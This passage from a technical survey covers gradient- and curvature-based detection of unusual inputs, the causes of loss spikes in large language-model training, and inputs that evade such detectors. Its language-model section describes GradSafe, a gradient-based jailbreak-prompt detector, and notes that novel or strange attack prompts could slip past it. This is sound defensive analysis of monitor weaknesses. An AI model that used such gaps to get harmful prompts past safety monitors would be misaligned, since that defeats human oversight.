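*Kernel PCA* looks for the usual directions among transformed features, and DICE keeps only the last-layer connections that contribute most to the class scores. GradPCA beat the strongest competing method only on the pretrained ImageNet network, and even there kernel PCA had a better FPR95 (56.1% against 66.2%). GradPCA's main advantage is consistency. It stayed near the top on the ImageNet network without pretraining, where kernel PCA fell to 78.7%, and it had the highest average AUROC over all six networks in the main comparison.

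The other two gradient methods were less dependable. Wu and colleagues' method had beaten the energy score by 6 percentage points of AUROC on their own ImageNet network, but in this comparison it was 6 points behind the energy score on the network without pretraining. More generally, methods that model where features or gradients usually fall tended to do best on pretrained networks, while confidence scores came closer to the best methods on networks without pretraining.

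The gradient for the last hidden layer depends only on the values entering that layer and on the parameters from that layer onward. An attacker who reproduces the values that an ordinary image produces there also reproduces that image's gradient exactly, however many entries it has. This weakens the argument by Seleznova and colleagues that gradients are harder for an attacker to imitate than features because they have many more entries.

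### Distances between gradients: GROOD

*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) compares gradients with one another directly. It adds an artificial point to the feature space and calculates how the loss would change if that point moved, rather than if the network's parameters changed.

1. Average the training features of each class to get one *prototype* per class.
2. Create an artificial unusual prototype. To do this, blend the early-layer values of training images half and half with those of another likely class, run the blends through the rest of the network, and average the resulting features.
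3. For a new image with features $h$, convert its distances to all the prototypes into probabilities, with nearer prototypes getting higher ones. Let $p_o$ be the probability of the unusual prototype, and $o$ its position.
4. Compute the gradient for that position, which has a simple formula:

$$g = p_o \, \frac{h - o}{\|h - o\|_2}$$

5. Score the image by the distance from $g$ to the nearest training gradient. A large distance suggests an unusual image.

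The gradient's length is $p_o$, and its direction shows on which side of the artificial prototype the image lies. ElAraby and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 how much the direction adds to detection. The table gives AUROCs for near and far unusual images.

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the artificial prototype | 79.9% | 84.3% |
| Gradient norm | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Distance between gradients (GROOD) | 91.2% | 93.8% |
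| KNN on the features | 90.6% | 93.0% |

Using the gradient's direction gave results 1 to 2 percentage points better than using its norm. GROOD beat KNN, which applies much the same nearest-neighbour idea to the features themselves, by less than 1 point.

The formula also limits how much gradient direction can help identify unusual images. If $p_o$ is 0.02 for an image and for its neighbours, their gradients can differ by at most 0.04, even if they point in opposite directions. An unusual image that the network places close to a class prototype will therefore look ordinary.

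On ImageNet, GROOD reached 78.9% for near images and 94.8% for far ones. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) gives more recent figures on the same benchmark for detectors that don't use gradients. SCALE reached 81.4% and 96.5%, while CTM, which measures only the angle between an image's features and the class averages, reached 75.7% and 95.2%. So a score based on direction in feature space can match GROOD on far images, though not on near ones.

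GROOD was more robust than GradNorm to a change of architecture. On a vision transformer, GROOD's AUROC for far images was 90.8%, about the same as KNN's 90.6%, while GradNorm's was 41.8%. On another transformer, Swin-T, GradNorm's AUROC fell to 35.5%, so its signal was reversed compared with ResNet-50.

ElAraby and colleagues also built the artificial prototype from 100 images from the collection they were testing. This raised the AUROC for far images on CIFAR-100 from 84.4% to 94.8%, but an operator would rarely have such images.

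### Curvature of an input's own loss

The gradient is the slope of the loss, and *curvature* is how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. With one parameter $w$, the losses $50w^2$ and $w^2/2$ both have a slope of 0 at $w = 0$, but at $w = 0.1$ their slopes are 10 and 0.1. With many parameters, the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. The sum of its diagonal entries, the *trace*, is a common measure of total curvature.

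Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the loss is flatter around a trained network's parameters for ordinary images than for unusual ones. On ImageNet, the average trace, a measure of curvature, was about 27,000 for ordinary images, 47,000 for unusual images similar to them and 61,000 for less similar ones. On CIFAR-10, it was seven times as large for similar unusual images as for ordinary ones.

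The full Hessian is too expensive to compute for every input, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the (negative) energy with respect to the features. Working out the second derivatives gives a score that needs only the class probabilities $p_k$ and the last layer's weights $w_k$ for each class:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k p_k \|w_k\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_k p_k w_k\Big\|^2$$

This score is the spread of the class weights around their average, with each class counting in proportion to its probability. With two classes it equals $p_1 p_2 \|w_1 - w_2\|^2$. If the classifier is evenly divided between classes with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 0.5. If the weights are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.1. An even split between a dog and a lorry therefore scores higher than an even split between two breeds of dog, although the highest class probability is 0.5 in both cases.

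If the weight vectors of all classes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the curvature score becomes $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$. This is nearly the same formula as the gradient score ExGrad. It equals half of ExGrad's output factor and leaves out the feature size, which reduced ExGrad's accuracy on ImageNet.

Before computing the probabilities, FOLD also divides the features by a power $\alpha$ of their length. With $\alpha = 0$ the features are unchanged, and with $\alpha = 1$ they all have length 1. Park and colleagues also computed the highest class probability from rescaled features, so readers can see where the improvement comes from. The table gives AUROCs for the better of partial and full rescaling.

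| Score | CIFAR-10, original features | CIFAR-10, rescaled | ImageNet (200 classes), original features | ImageNet (200 classes), rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 89.8% | 92.0% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| FOLD | 89.7% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 88.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the rescaling produced almost all of the gain. Curvature added less than half a percentage point to the rescaled class probability on either dataset.

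FOLD's performance depends heavily on $\alpha$. Full rescaling worked well on CIFAR-10 but reduced FOLD's AUROC to 62.2% on the 200 ImageNet classes. With a suitable $\alpha$ for each dataset, FOLD averaged 87.2% over four datasets, compared with 86.3% for ReAct and 86.2% for KNN. Park and colleagues also developed a way to choose $\alpha$ from ordinary images alone, by hiding the score of an image's true class to imitate an unknown class. With this method, FOLD averaged 86.2%, the same as KNN. FOLD remains attractive because it takes hardly longer than running the classifier.

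### Curvature of the training loss

Two older methods instead use curvature to find out whether the training data determine the prediction. They measure it for the training loss rather than for the new input.

Suppose the training loss of the network with two parameters rises steeply along the diagonal (1, 1) but stays flat along (1, −1). Moving the parameters along the flat direction gives another model that fits the training data equally well. The two models agree on a new input whose prediction has the gradient (3, 3), but disagree on one whose prediction has the gradient (3, −3). The training data do not determine the answer for the second input, so the network's output depends partly on where training happened to stop.

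In 2019, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour introduced *local ensembles*, a method based on this principle. It finds the directions in which the training loss curves most sharply, removes them from the gradient of the new prediction, and uses the length of what remains as the score. It needs no target because it uses the gradient of the prediction itself.

SCOD, which Sharma, Azizan and Pavone proposed in 2021, avoids a sharp division between steep and flat directions. It estimates the curvature with the Fisher information matrix of the training data, $F$, and stores only a compressed version of it. For a model with a single numerical output and fixed noise, its score is in essence

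$$g^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the prediction and $\lambda$ is a constant for directions about which the data say little. This resembles the Fisher-scaled score, but that score uses the gradient of the loss, so it also reflects the size of the error.

Suppose the curvature is 100 along the diagonal and 0 across it, and $\lambda = 1$. The table compares three gradients.

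| Gradient of the prediction | Share along the usual direction | Local ensembles | SCOD (simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 4.24 | 18 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

A detector that uses only the share, as GradPCA does, treats the last two gradients as equally suspicious. The curvature-based scores also account for length. They are much lower for (0.3, −0.3), since moving the parameters across the diagonal would hardly change that prediction. This makes them a better guide to whether an answer is reliable, but not necessarily to whether the input is new, because an unfamiliar input gets a low score if the training data determine its answer.

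### Information beyond the features

Igoe and colleagues criticized gradient norms because the last layer's gradient contains no information beyond the features and outputs. Using the gradient's direction does not by itself answer this criticism. The formulas for GradOrth, GROOD and FOLD use only features, outputs, last-layer weights and stored summaries of the training data. Reasoning about gradients or curvature led to these formulas, but a deployed monitor does not need to compute a gradient through the network to use them.

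The algebra does not apply to Wu and colleagues' method or GradPCA, because their gradients depend on values from earlier layers. Nor does it apply to local ensembles and SCOD when they cover the whole network. But the gradients may still add nothing to what a detector could learn from those earlier values. GradPCA's default score, for example, is a fixed function of the values entering the last hidden layer, which a detector could use directly. To show that the gradient matters, an experiment would have to include a non-gradient detector with the same layers, training examples and amount of tuning.

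Wu and colleagues came closest to such an experiment by using KNN on both features and gradients, which adds no trained layer to either. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, gradients raised the average AUROC from 85.3% to 87.6%, but lowered AUROC on the SUN scenes from 81.6% to 66.9%. The features came from a single layer, while the gradients covered the whole network. These results make it plausible that gradients from earlier layers contain useful information, but they don't show that a detector needs gradients to obtain it.

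### Language models

GradSafe (Xie et al., 2024) uses gradient direction to detect prompts that ask a language model for harmful content, including *jailbreaks*, which are written to get around the model's safety training. A prompt comes without a correct answer, so GradSafe uses the reply "Sure" as an artificial target.

1. Take two unsafe and two safe prompts as references, pair each with the reply "Sure", and compute the gradients of the loss.
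2. Divide the model's weight matrices into rows and columns. Keep those in which the unsafe prompts' gradients point in similar directions and the safe prompts' gradients do not.
3. Pair a new prompt with "Sure" and compute its gradient for the selected parameters.
4. Average its cosine similarity to the unsafe references, and flag the prompt if the result is high.

Xie and colleagues applied GradSafe to Llama 2 without training the model further. They tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests, and on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. GradSafe outperformed Llama Guard, which Meta had fine-tuned on a large dataset for this kind of task.

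The result shows that a few parameters' gradients can identify a known kind of prompt from very few examples, but not that gradients detect novelty. GradSafe flags prompts that resemble its unsafe references, whereas GradPCA flags inputs that differ from the training data. A strange prompt that resembles neither the safe nor the unsafe references would have a low similarity to the unsafe ones and pass as safe. A new type of attack might also pass if it led the model to comply by a different route.

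EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has studied a problem closer to novelty detection. Its researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another, depending, for example, on which person's name appeared in the prompt. They trained a detector on examples of the normal behaviour, then tested whether it could detect when the model switched to the other. As inputs to the detector, they compared activations, the numbers passing through the model, with *attributions*, which use gradients to estimate how much each activation influenced the output.

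EleutherAI found that attributions had no consistent advantage over plain activations, although in principle they should help, because an activation can be unusual without affecting the answer. EleutherAI took gradients with respect to activations, not parameters, so the result does not rule out a method like GradPCA for language models. But anyone who proposes such a method should first compare it with a simple detector on the activations.

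## Large updates without an unusual input

Developers of large language models usually log the loss and the gradient norm at every training step, so training runs provide the best records of sudden large updates. The event they investigate most is the *loss spike*, a sharp jump in the loss that often fades within a few steps. In the run that *K2-V2* (2025) describes, gradient spikes clustered in the same periods as loss spikes. Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model, noticed that unusually large updates always came before its loss spikes. But Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* that the gradient norm can also jump without a loss spike.

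One unusual document can rarely explain a spike, because its gradient is averaged with those of many others in a large batch. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models, processed about 34 million tokens per step, or about 4,100 sequences, so a single unusual sequence would need an extreme gradient to change the average noticeably.

### Replaying the same data

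PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training, according to *COPUS* (2026). Molybog and colleagues report that after a spike, its developers restarted from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200–500 batches, including those from just before and during it. The spike did not come back.

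The loss spikes in PaLM's training most likely occurred only when particular batches coincided with particular parameter states. Skipping the batches around a spike prevented it, which suggests that the parameter state alone was not enough to cause it. The PaLM team also trained on the skipped batches from a different state of the model and saw no spike, which suggests that the data alone was not enough either.

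The second half of that argument is weaker than the first, because skipping a batch may only postpone a spike. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average and restored the optimiser's earlier state each time, but further spikes still followed. They conclude that the instability was in the parameters and the optimiser, and that filtering the data treats a symptom. Their models were small and they had raised the learning rate to provoke spikes, so PaLM's spikes may have depended more on the data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, also attributes spikes to interactions between data and optimiser state. Ling's developers skip the affected update and put the same data back into later batches, which would make little sense if the data itself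 were harmful.

*K2-Horizon* describes an accidental version of PaLM's test. Near step 199,555 the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked at that step or within the next four. After a return to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble. If every attempt read the same batches, the batches that harmed the model restarted from step 199,500 did not harm the model retrained from step 196,000, which presumably had slightly different parameters because of rounding differences. The run then had trouble around step 200,520 and resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a return to an earlier one got it through.

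The smaller K2-Horizon models provide a comparison that does not depend on restarts. Two pairs of models saw identical batches at every step, yet their numbers of spikes were very different:

| Pair trained on identical batches | Spike episodes |
|---|---|
| 3.7 billion parameters / 36 billion | 226 / 33 |
| 7 billion parameters / 32 billion | 509 / 105 |

The counts are not perfectly comparable because the detector measured each model's loss against its own recent fluctuations. They also include spikes on branches that the developers later discarded. Even so, most of the batches that coincided with a spike in the 7-billion-parameter model cannot have caused one in the 32-billion-parameter model.

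### Spikes that led to repeated text

The batches where spikes occur do sometimes contain unusual data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open language model OLMo 2, describes finding long stretches of the same few repeated tokens in many of the batches where an earlier model had spiked. The developers then removed every document in which a run of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row, and made the training code ignore any such sequences that remained. Gradient spikes became less frequent but did not stop.

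The same repeated text could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or with the data in one order but not another. It also appeared in batches that caused no spike. Spikes also depended on factors other than the data. In a test designed to produce spikes quickly, the developers changed only the parameters' random starting values, and the share of steps with a gradient norm at least seven standard deviations from its recent average fell from 0.40% to 0.03%.

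*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also traces two spikes at the very start of training to sequences with hardly any variety, such as a single token filling the whole context. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the gradient norm exceeded 1.0 on only 0.16% of steps after warm-up, and never on two steps in a row. The report considers this consistent with low-variety batches, which is a plausible guess rather than a finding.

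In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and trained each model 20 times with different random seeds. They counted a run as failed if the loss rose and stayed high, ignoring brief spikes. No model trained on clean text failed. With noise, some runs failed while others with the same settings did not. Deeper models were more vulnerable, and one with 35 layers failed in 15% of runs when 5% of its tokens were noise.

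The effects of different kinds of noise bear on whether large updates reveal unfamiliar inputs. Noise drawn from only five different tokens did the most damage, but it hardly mattered which five. Tokens that never occurred in the clean text were about as harmful as very common ones, whereas they should have been worse if unfamiliarity were the cause. The harm seems to have come from the lack of variety, so a monitor based on spikes in training would find repetitive text more reliably than new text.

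### A learning rate too high for the curvature

Gradients can also grow while the data stay exactly the same. Take the one-parameter model from the first section, which predicts $w \times x$ and has half the squared error as its loss. Give it the input 3 and the target 6.3 at every step, so the best value of $w$ is 2.1. The curvature of the loss is $x^2 = 9$, and each learning step multiplies the distance from the best value by a fixed factor:

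$$w_{\text{new}} - 2.1 = (1 - 9\eta)\,(w_{\text{old}} - 2.1)$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.2, the factor is −0.8. Each step overshoots the best value slightly and ends up closer to it. With a learning rate of 0.25, the factor is −1.25, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Starting from $w = 2$, the gradient changes as follows:

| Learning rate | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
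|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 8.38 |

For plain gradient descent, the factor reaches −1 when the learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.22 here. Above this limit, a monitor would record steadily larger updates for an input that the model has trained on at every step.

In this example the growth never stops, but curvature in a real network changes as the parameters move, so an unstable stretch can end by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows this with two parameters and the loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2/2$, whose curvature along the bottom of its valley is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. With a learning rate of 0.95, the limit on the curvature is 2.11. When the model starts where the curvature is above this limit, it overshoots, and its loss rises tenfold within two steps. It then settles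 where the curvature is 2.01. The result looks like a typical loss spike, although the data does not change. Whether spikes in large training runs arise this way is still an open question, according to the paper.

Learning-rate schedules provide some indirect evidence that high learning rates might contribute to spikes. In the K2-Horizon model whose learning rate fell steadily during training, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43–67% in the runs that kept the rate at its peak. The model with the falling rate was also by far the smallest, so the schedule may not account for the whole difference.

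### Adam's running average falls behind

Most large models use the optimiser Adam or a close relative. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, which serves as an estimate of the gradient's variance around zero:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \beta_2\, v_{\text{old}} + (1 - \beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad \text{update} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

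Here $g$ is the current gradient, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The constant $\beta_2$ sets how slowly $v$ changes, and $\beta_1$ does the same for $m$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives parameters with small gradients relatively larger steps. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how this division can cause a loss spike.

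1. As the model learns, its gradients shrink, and $v$ shrinks after them.
2. Dividing by a smaller $\sqrt{v}$ makes the effective learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, larger. Eventually it passes the stability limit for the curvature.
3. The parameters start to overshoot and the gradients grow. But old, small gradients still dominate $v$, so it goes on falling and makes the instability worse.
4. Once the gradients are large enough to dominate the average, $v$ rises, the steps become smaller and the loss recovers.

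Bai and colleagues reproduced the whole cycle on the loss $\theta^2/2$, which has a constant curvature of 1 and involves no data. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, momentum raises the limit on the effective learning rate $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ from 2 to 38. If $\eta = 0.01$, $\sqrt{v}$ starts at 0.01, and the gradients have become negligible, then with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, $\sqrt{v}$ falls by about 0.5% per step and the effective learning rate crosses the limit after about 720 steps. In their experiment, the spike began at step 782, and $v$ did not start to rise until step 845. When they made both averages respond much faster, the loss showed small oscillations instead of a spike.

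The same cycle seems to occur in real networks. Bai and colleagues trained a small network with Adam on the same 200 data points throughout, and its loss spiked seven times. In a language model with 187 million parameters, lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less frequent, and gradients in some layers had become unusually *small* before the spike they examined closely. Their proof covers only the one-dimensional case, and they expect that curvature and Adam's averages act together in large models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) similarly reports that its developers could not trace spikes in their chemistry models to particular data, that spikes appeared under several shufflings of the data, and that lowering $\beta_2$ stabilised training.

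An ordinary change of settings can also cause large updates. *COPUS* describes a system that changes the batch size during training. A larger batch comes with a higher learning rate, but for a few steps the average $v$ still reflects the gradients of the old batches, so the updates are too large.

Molybog and colleagues propose another way Adam can fail, based on a training run of a model with 546 billion parameters. Gradients in some early layers had fallen below $\varepsilon$, which was $10^{-8}$, so the parameters there had almost stopped changing. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been $10^{-10}$ and then rises to $10^{-7}$ for one step. With their settings, its update becomes about thirty times as large, although a gradient of $10^{-7}$ is too small to notice in the norm for the whole network. They suggest that a rare batch can enlarge updates across a whole layer in this way,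 and that these updates lead to still larger gradients, which enlarge the updates further. This would explain PaLM's result, because the batch does harm only when the layer's gradients have already become very small.

Low numerical precision is another internal cause. Language models often use 16-bit numbers during training, which are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2 but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. If the scores for all possible next tokens drift to large values together, rounding erases the differences between them. At the highest learning rate Chen and colleagues tried in this comparison, all five models with a 16-bit last layer eventually failed, while none of the five with a 32-bit last layer did. These failures were slow and permanent, unlike the brief spikes above.

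### Familiar inputs with large gradients

No optimiser updates a frozen model's parameters, so instability cannot explain a large gradient in such a model. Ordinary data can still produce one when the loss uses a true target. The clearest example is a wrong label, which gave the largest gradient in the earlier table of targets.

An unpredictable outcome, like the next frame of television static, has a similar effect even when no one has made an error. Suppose a two-class classifier correctly gives 99% probability to one class for a certain kind of input. In the 1% of cases where the other class is the right answer, the output factor in the last-layer formula is 1.98 instead of 0.02, so the gradient is 99 times as large. If all ten digits are equally likely at each position in a telephone number, a language model's output factor is 1.8 at every digit, compared with 0.04 for a word that the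 model predicts with 98% confidence.

Hard examples fall between these cases. A photograph of a dog half hidden behind a fence is normal, but a classifier may need many passes to learn it. Researchers looking for the most useful training data have ranked whole datasets by gradient size, so their results show which examples have the largest gradients.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced the *GraNd* score, the norm of the loss gradient for one training example, averaged over several networks early in training. They also used a score that takes less compute, the length of the error $p - t$, which is the output factor with a different norm. Discarding the half of CIFAR-10 ranked lowest by this second score slightly improved accuracy on new images, so most high-ranked images must be sound and informative. But leaving out a few of the very highest-ranked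 images also improved accuracy, and the improvement was greater when some of the labels were wrong. So the ranking tends to put mislabelled and confusing images first and hard but useful ones after them.

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2022), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, used a different gradient, that of a class score with respect to each pixel of an image, and measured how much it varies between checkpoints. Images with a high variance often had cluttered backgrounds or showed objects from odd angles, and corrupted or memorised examples were overrepresented among them. Agarwal and colleagues also found the score useful for detecting out-of-distribution images, so a high score can come from a new kind of object or from a familiar one photographed badly.

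### Checks that separate the causes

An engineer who sees a large update can run three checks on saved copies of the model.

Another test is to recompute the gradient from a different checkpoint, with the same input and target. If the gradient is large at one checkpoint and ordinary at the other, the state of the model played a part. The checkpoints have to be far enough apart. In *K2-Horizon*, restarting 38 steps before the trouble usually reproduced it, while restarting about 3,500 steps before it did not. A single gradient may also not be enough, because instability can take many steps to build up. PaLM's developers trained through the whole group of batches again, which tests the updates as well as the first gradient.

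One way to test whether an input caused a large update is to recompute the update without that input. In a batch, this means leaving out one example and checking whether the average gradient returns to normal. In a learner that takes one input at a time, it means setting the gradient to zero and calculating the update the optimiser would still make. Momentum can keep that update large, as in the one-weight Titans example. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam's next update after a zero gradient is still about 92% as large as the previous one.

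If removing an input also removes the large gradient, the gradient came from that input, but the input may still be ordinary. Chen and colleagues found that ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes in one model, though the model also learned less well. In another run, the worst prediction during a spike had a loss of 610. The text was an ordinary phrase about a war commemoration, and the model had to complete the word "Commandery". When they replaced the last token before the prediction with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7, even though the original ending no longer made sense.

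**Inspecting the input and its target** is the only one of the three checks that can distinguish an unusual input from a wrong label or an unpredictable outcome, as the table of expected results shows. The OLMo 2 and Mellum2 teams found repeated text this way.

| Cause | From another checkpoint | Without the input | On inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable parameters or optimiser | Usually ordinary | Often still large, or large again soon | Nothing odd |
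| Data and model state together | Usually ordinary | Ordinary | Sometimes repeated text, sometimes nothing odd |
| Wrong label | Large, unless the model has memorised it | Ordinary | Target is wrong |
| Unpredictable outcome | Large | Ordinary | Similar inputs have different targets |
| Unusual input | Large, until the model learns it | Ordinary | Unlike the training data |

These expectations follow from the mechanisms above, and nobody has measured how often the checks identify the right cause. The checks work less well on inputs that people cannot easily judge, such as industrial sensor readings.

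Measurements inside the network may help when the checks disagree. Zhang and colleagues compared failures caused by noisy text with those caused by a high learning rate, using the attention scores that determine how strongly one token draws on another. Settings with a high learning rate became unstable only when the largest score exceeded about 4,000, while those with noisy text became unstable from about 1,800. Their models lacked the normalisation that OLMo 2 and many other recent models apply to these scores, so models with it would need new thresholds.

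## Unusual inputs that produce small gradients

Nobody has established why unusual paths in the Argoverse driving data often had smaller gradients than ordinary ones. But unusual inputs can produce small gradients in several ways, some of which follow from the formulas for the gradient.

### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if all the numbers in almost any input to such a classifier are multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, the probability of one class approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows.

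1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. As $\alpha$ grows, the input crosses some of the boundaries between regions, then stays in one region for good.
3. From there on, the gap between the highest score and every other score grows in proportion to $\alpha$. (This requires that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, which would be very odd in a trained network.)
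4. The softmax function turns a gap of $d$ into a probability ratio of $e^d$, so the probabilities of the other classes shrink exponentially.

Hein and colleagues do not discuss parameter gradients, but the last-layer formula supplies the consequence. If the target is the model's own prediction, class $k$, the gradient norm is the size of the features times $2(1 - p_k)$. The features grow at most linearly, while the remaining error $1 - p_k$ shrinks exponentially:

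$$\|h\|_1 \cdot 2(1-p_k) \;\le\; (a + b\alpha)\, c\, e^{-\delta\alpha} \;\to\; 0$$

Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\delta$ are constants, and $\delta$ is the rate at which the gap to the second-highest score grows. With a uniform target over $C$ classes, the output factor instead approaches $2(1 - 1/C)$, so the norm grows with the features.

Suppose a two-class network has features of total size $10\alpha$ and a score gap of $2\alpha$:

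| $\alpha$ | Probability of the other class | Gradient norm, own prediction | Gradient norm, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.72 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 0.0000002% | 0.0000004 | 100.0 |

A monitor that uses the model's own prediction as the target and flags large gradients would accept the most extreme inputs most readily. GradNorm, which uses a uniform target and flags small gradients, would accept them too. Using gradients from earlier layers doesn't help when the target is the model's own prediction, because the error reaching those layers shrinks exponentially while the values entering them grow only linearly. Using the true label as the target would help if the prediction were wrong, because the gradient would then be very large.

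How much an input must be scaled up to produce a confident prediction depends on the network. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Pixel values in real images have a maximum, but when they brought the scaled noise back within the permitted range, at least 98.7% of it still received a confidence above 95% on every dataset. Training the networks to be unsure about noise reduced this share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for house numbers.

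More natural kinds of unusual input tend to have the opposite effect to scaled noise. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise, sketches instead of photographs, and new kinds of product review. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant, roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that guess is the uniform distribution. In the networks they examined more closely, the features in later layers also became smaller.

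GradNorm relies on smaller features and less certain outputs, so it should work on inputs like these. When the target is the model's own prediction, smaller features reduce the gradient but less certain outputs increase it, so the features would have to shrink a great deal for the input to go undetected. In the earlier table of targets, the familiar input had features of size 10 and a gradient norm of 0.4. An input that left the three-class model completely undecided would have a smaller norm only if its features were below 0.3.

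Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern, and inputs chosen by an adversary need not produce large gradients.

### Autoencoders that reconstruct too much

An autoencoder can fail in a similar way. If its training points all lie on a diagonal, as (1, 1) and (2, 2) do, it can compress each point to a single number and copy that number into both positions. The same rule reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, although no training point was near it. The error is zero, so the gradient of the squared error is zero in every layer. GradCon measures the gradient's direction, so it could in principle use a tiny gradient, but not a zero gradient, because that has no direction.

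In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved that linear autoencoders can reconstruct unusual inputs with low error, and found that nonlinear ones can too. They trained a nonlinear autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers, then searched the space of compressed images for places with a low reconstruction error. One of the images they found resembled none of the three digits but had an error of only 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

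These are squared errors, so the new image's error vector was about 4% as long as that of the best-reconstructed training image. In a fully connected last layer, the weight gradient is proportional to the error times the layer's input, so the input features would have to be about 25 times as large to produce an equally large gradient. Bouman and Heskes did not compute gradients, but a large one seems unlikely here.

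The flaw appeared in only some autoencoders, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting values. In some runs, the regions of low error vanished after one pass through the data and came back after the next. An autoencoder that has done well on a handful of known anomalies may therefore still have such regions. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for them before relying on the model.

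### Information lost in training

A classifier doesn't need information that doesn't help it choose between its classes. If all its training images are microscope slides of colon tissue, recognising that an image is a slide doesn't help, since every image is one. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) call such shared properties *domain features*. They prove that a classifier's internal representation will contain no information about domain features if training compresses the representation as far as the task allows and the domain features are statistically independent of the features that determine the class.

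The classifier might then process a photograph of a brick wall as though it were a slide with a certain pattern of cells. If the features and class probabilities look ordinary, every last-layer gradient computed with an artificial target also looks ordinary, regardless of whether the monitor treats large or small gradients as suspicious.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite pictures or playing cards. They held back a third of the classes in each dataset as unusual images from the *same* domain, and used digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and ordinary photographs as images from *different* domains. The most telling comparison involves DINOv2, an image network already trained on a large and varied collection. They used it both as it was and after further training on each narrow dataset. The table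 gives the average FPR95 over ten of the datasets. (They left out the eleventh, pictures of rocks, as an outlier.)

| Detector | New class, same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| KNN, original DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| KNN, after narrow training | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Energy, after narrow training | 65.0% | 37.3% |
| Highest class probability, after narrow training | 65.4% | 43.0% |

Narrow training made KNN better at detecting a new class but much worse at detecting a different kind of image. KNN still did far better than a detector with no information, which would have an FPR95 of about 95%, so these networks did not reach the extreme that the theorem describes. But individual cases came close. When Yang and colleagues trained another network, ResNet-50, on colon slides and used the highest class probability as the detector, it accepted as ordinary 96.1% of texture photographs, 38.2%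 of handwritten digits and only 3.3% of chest X-rays.

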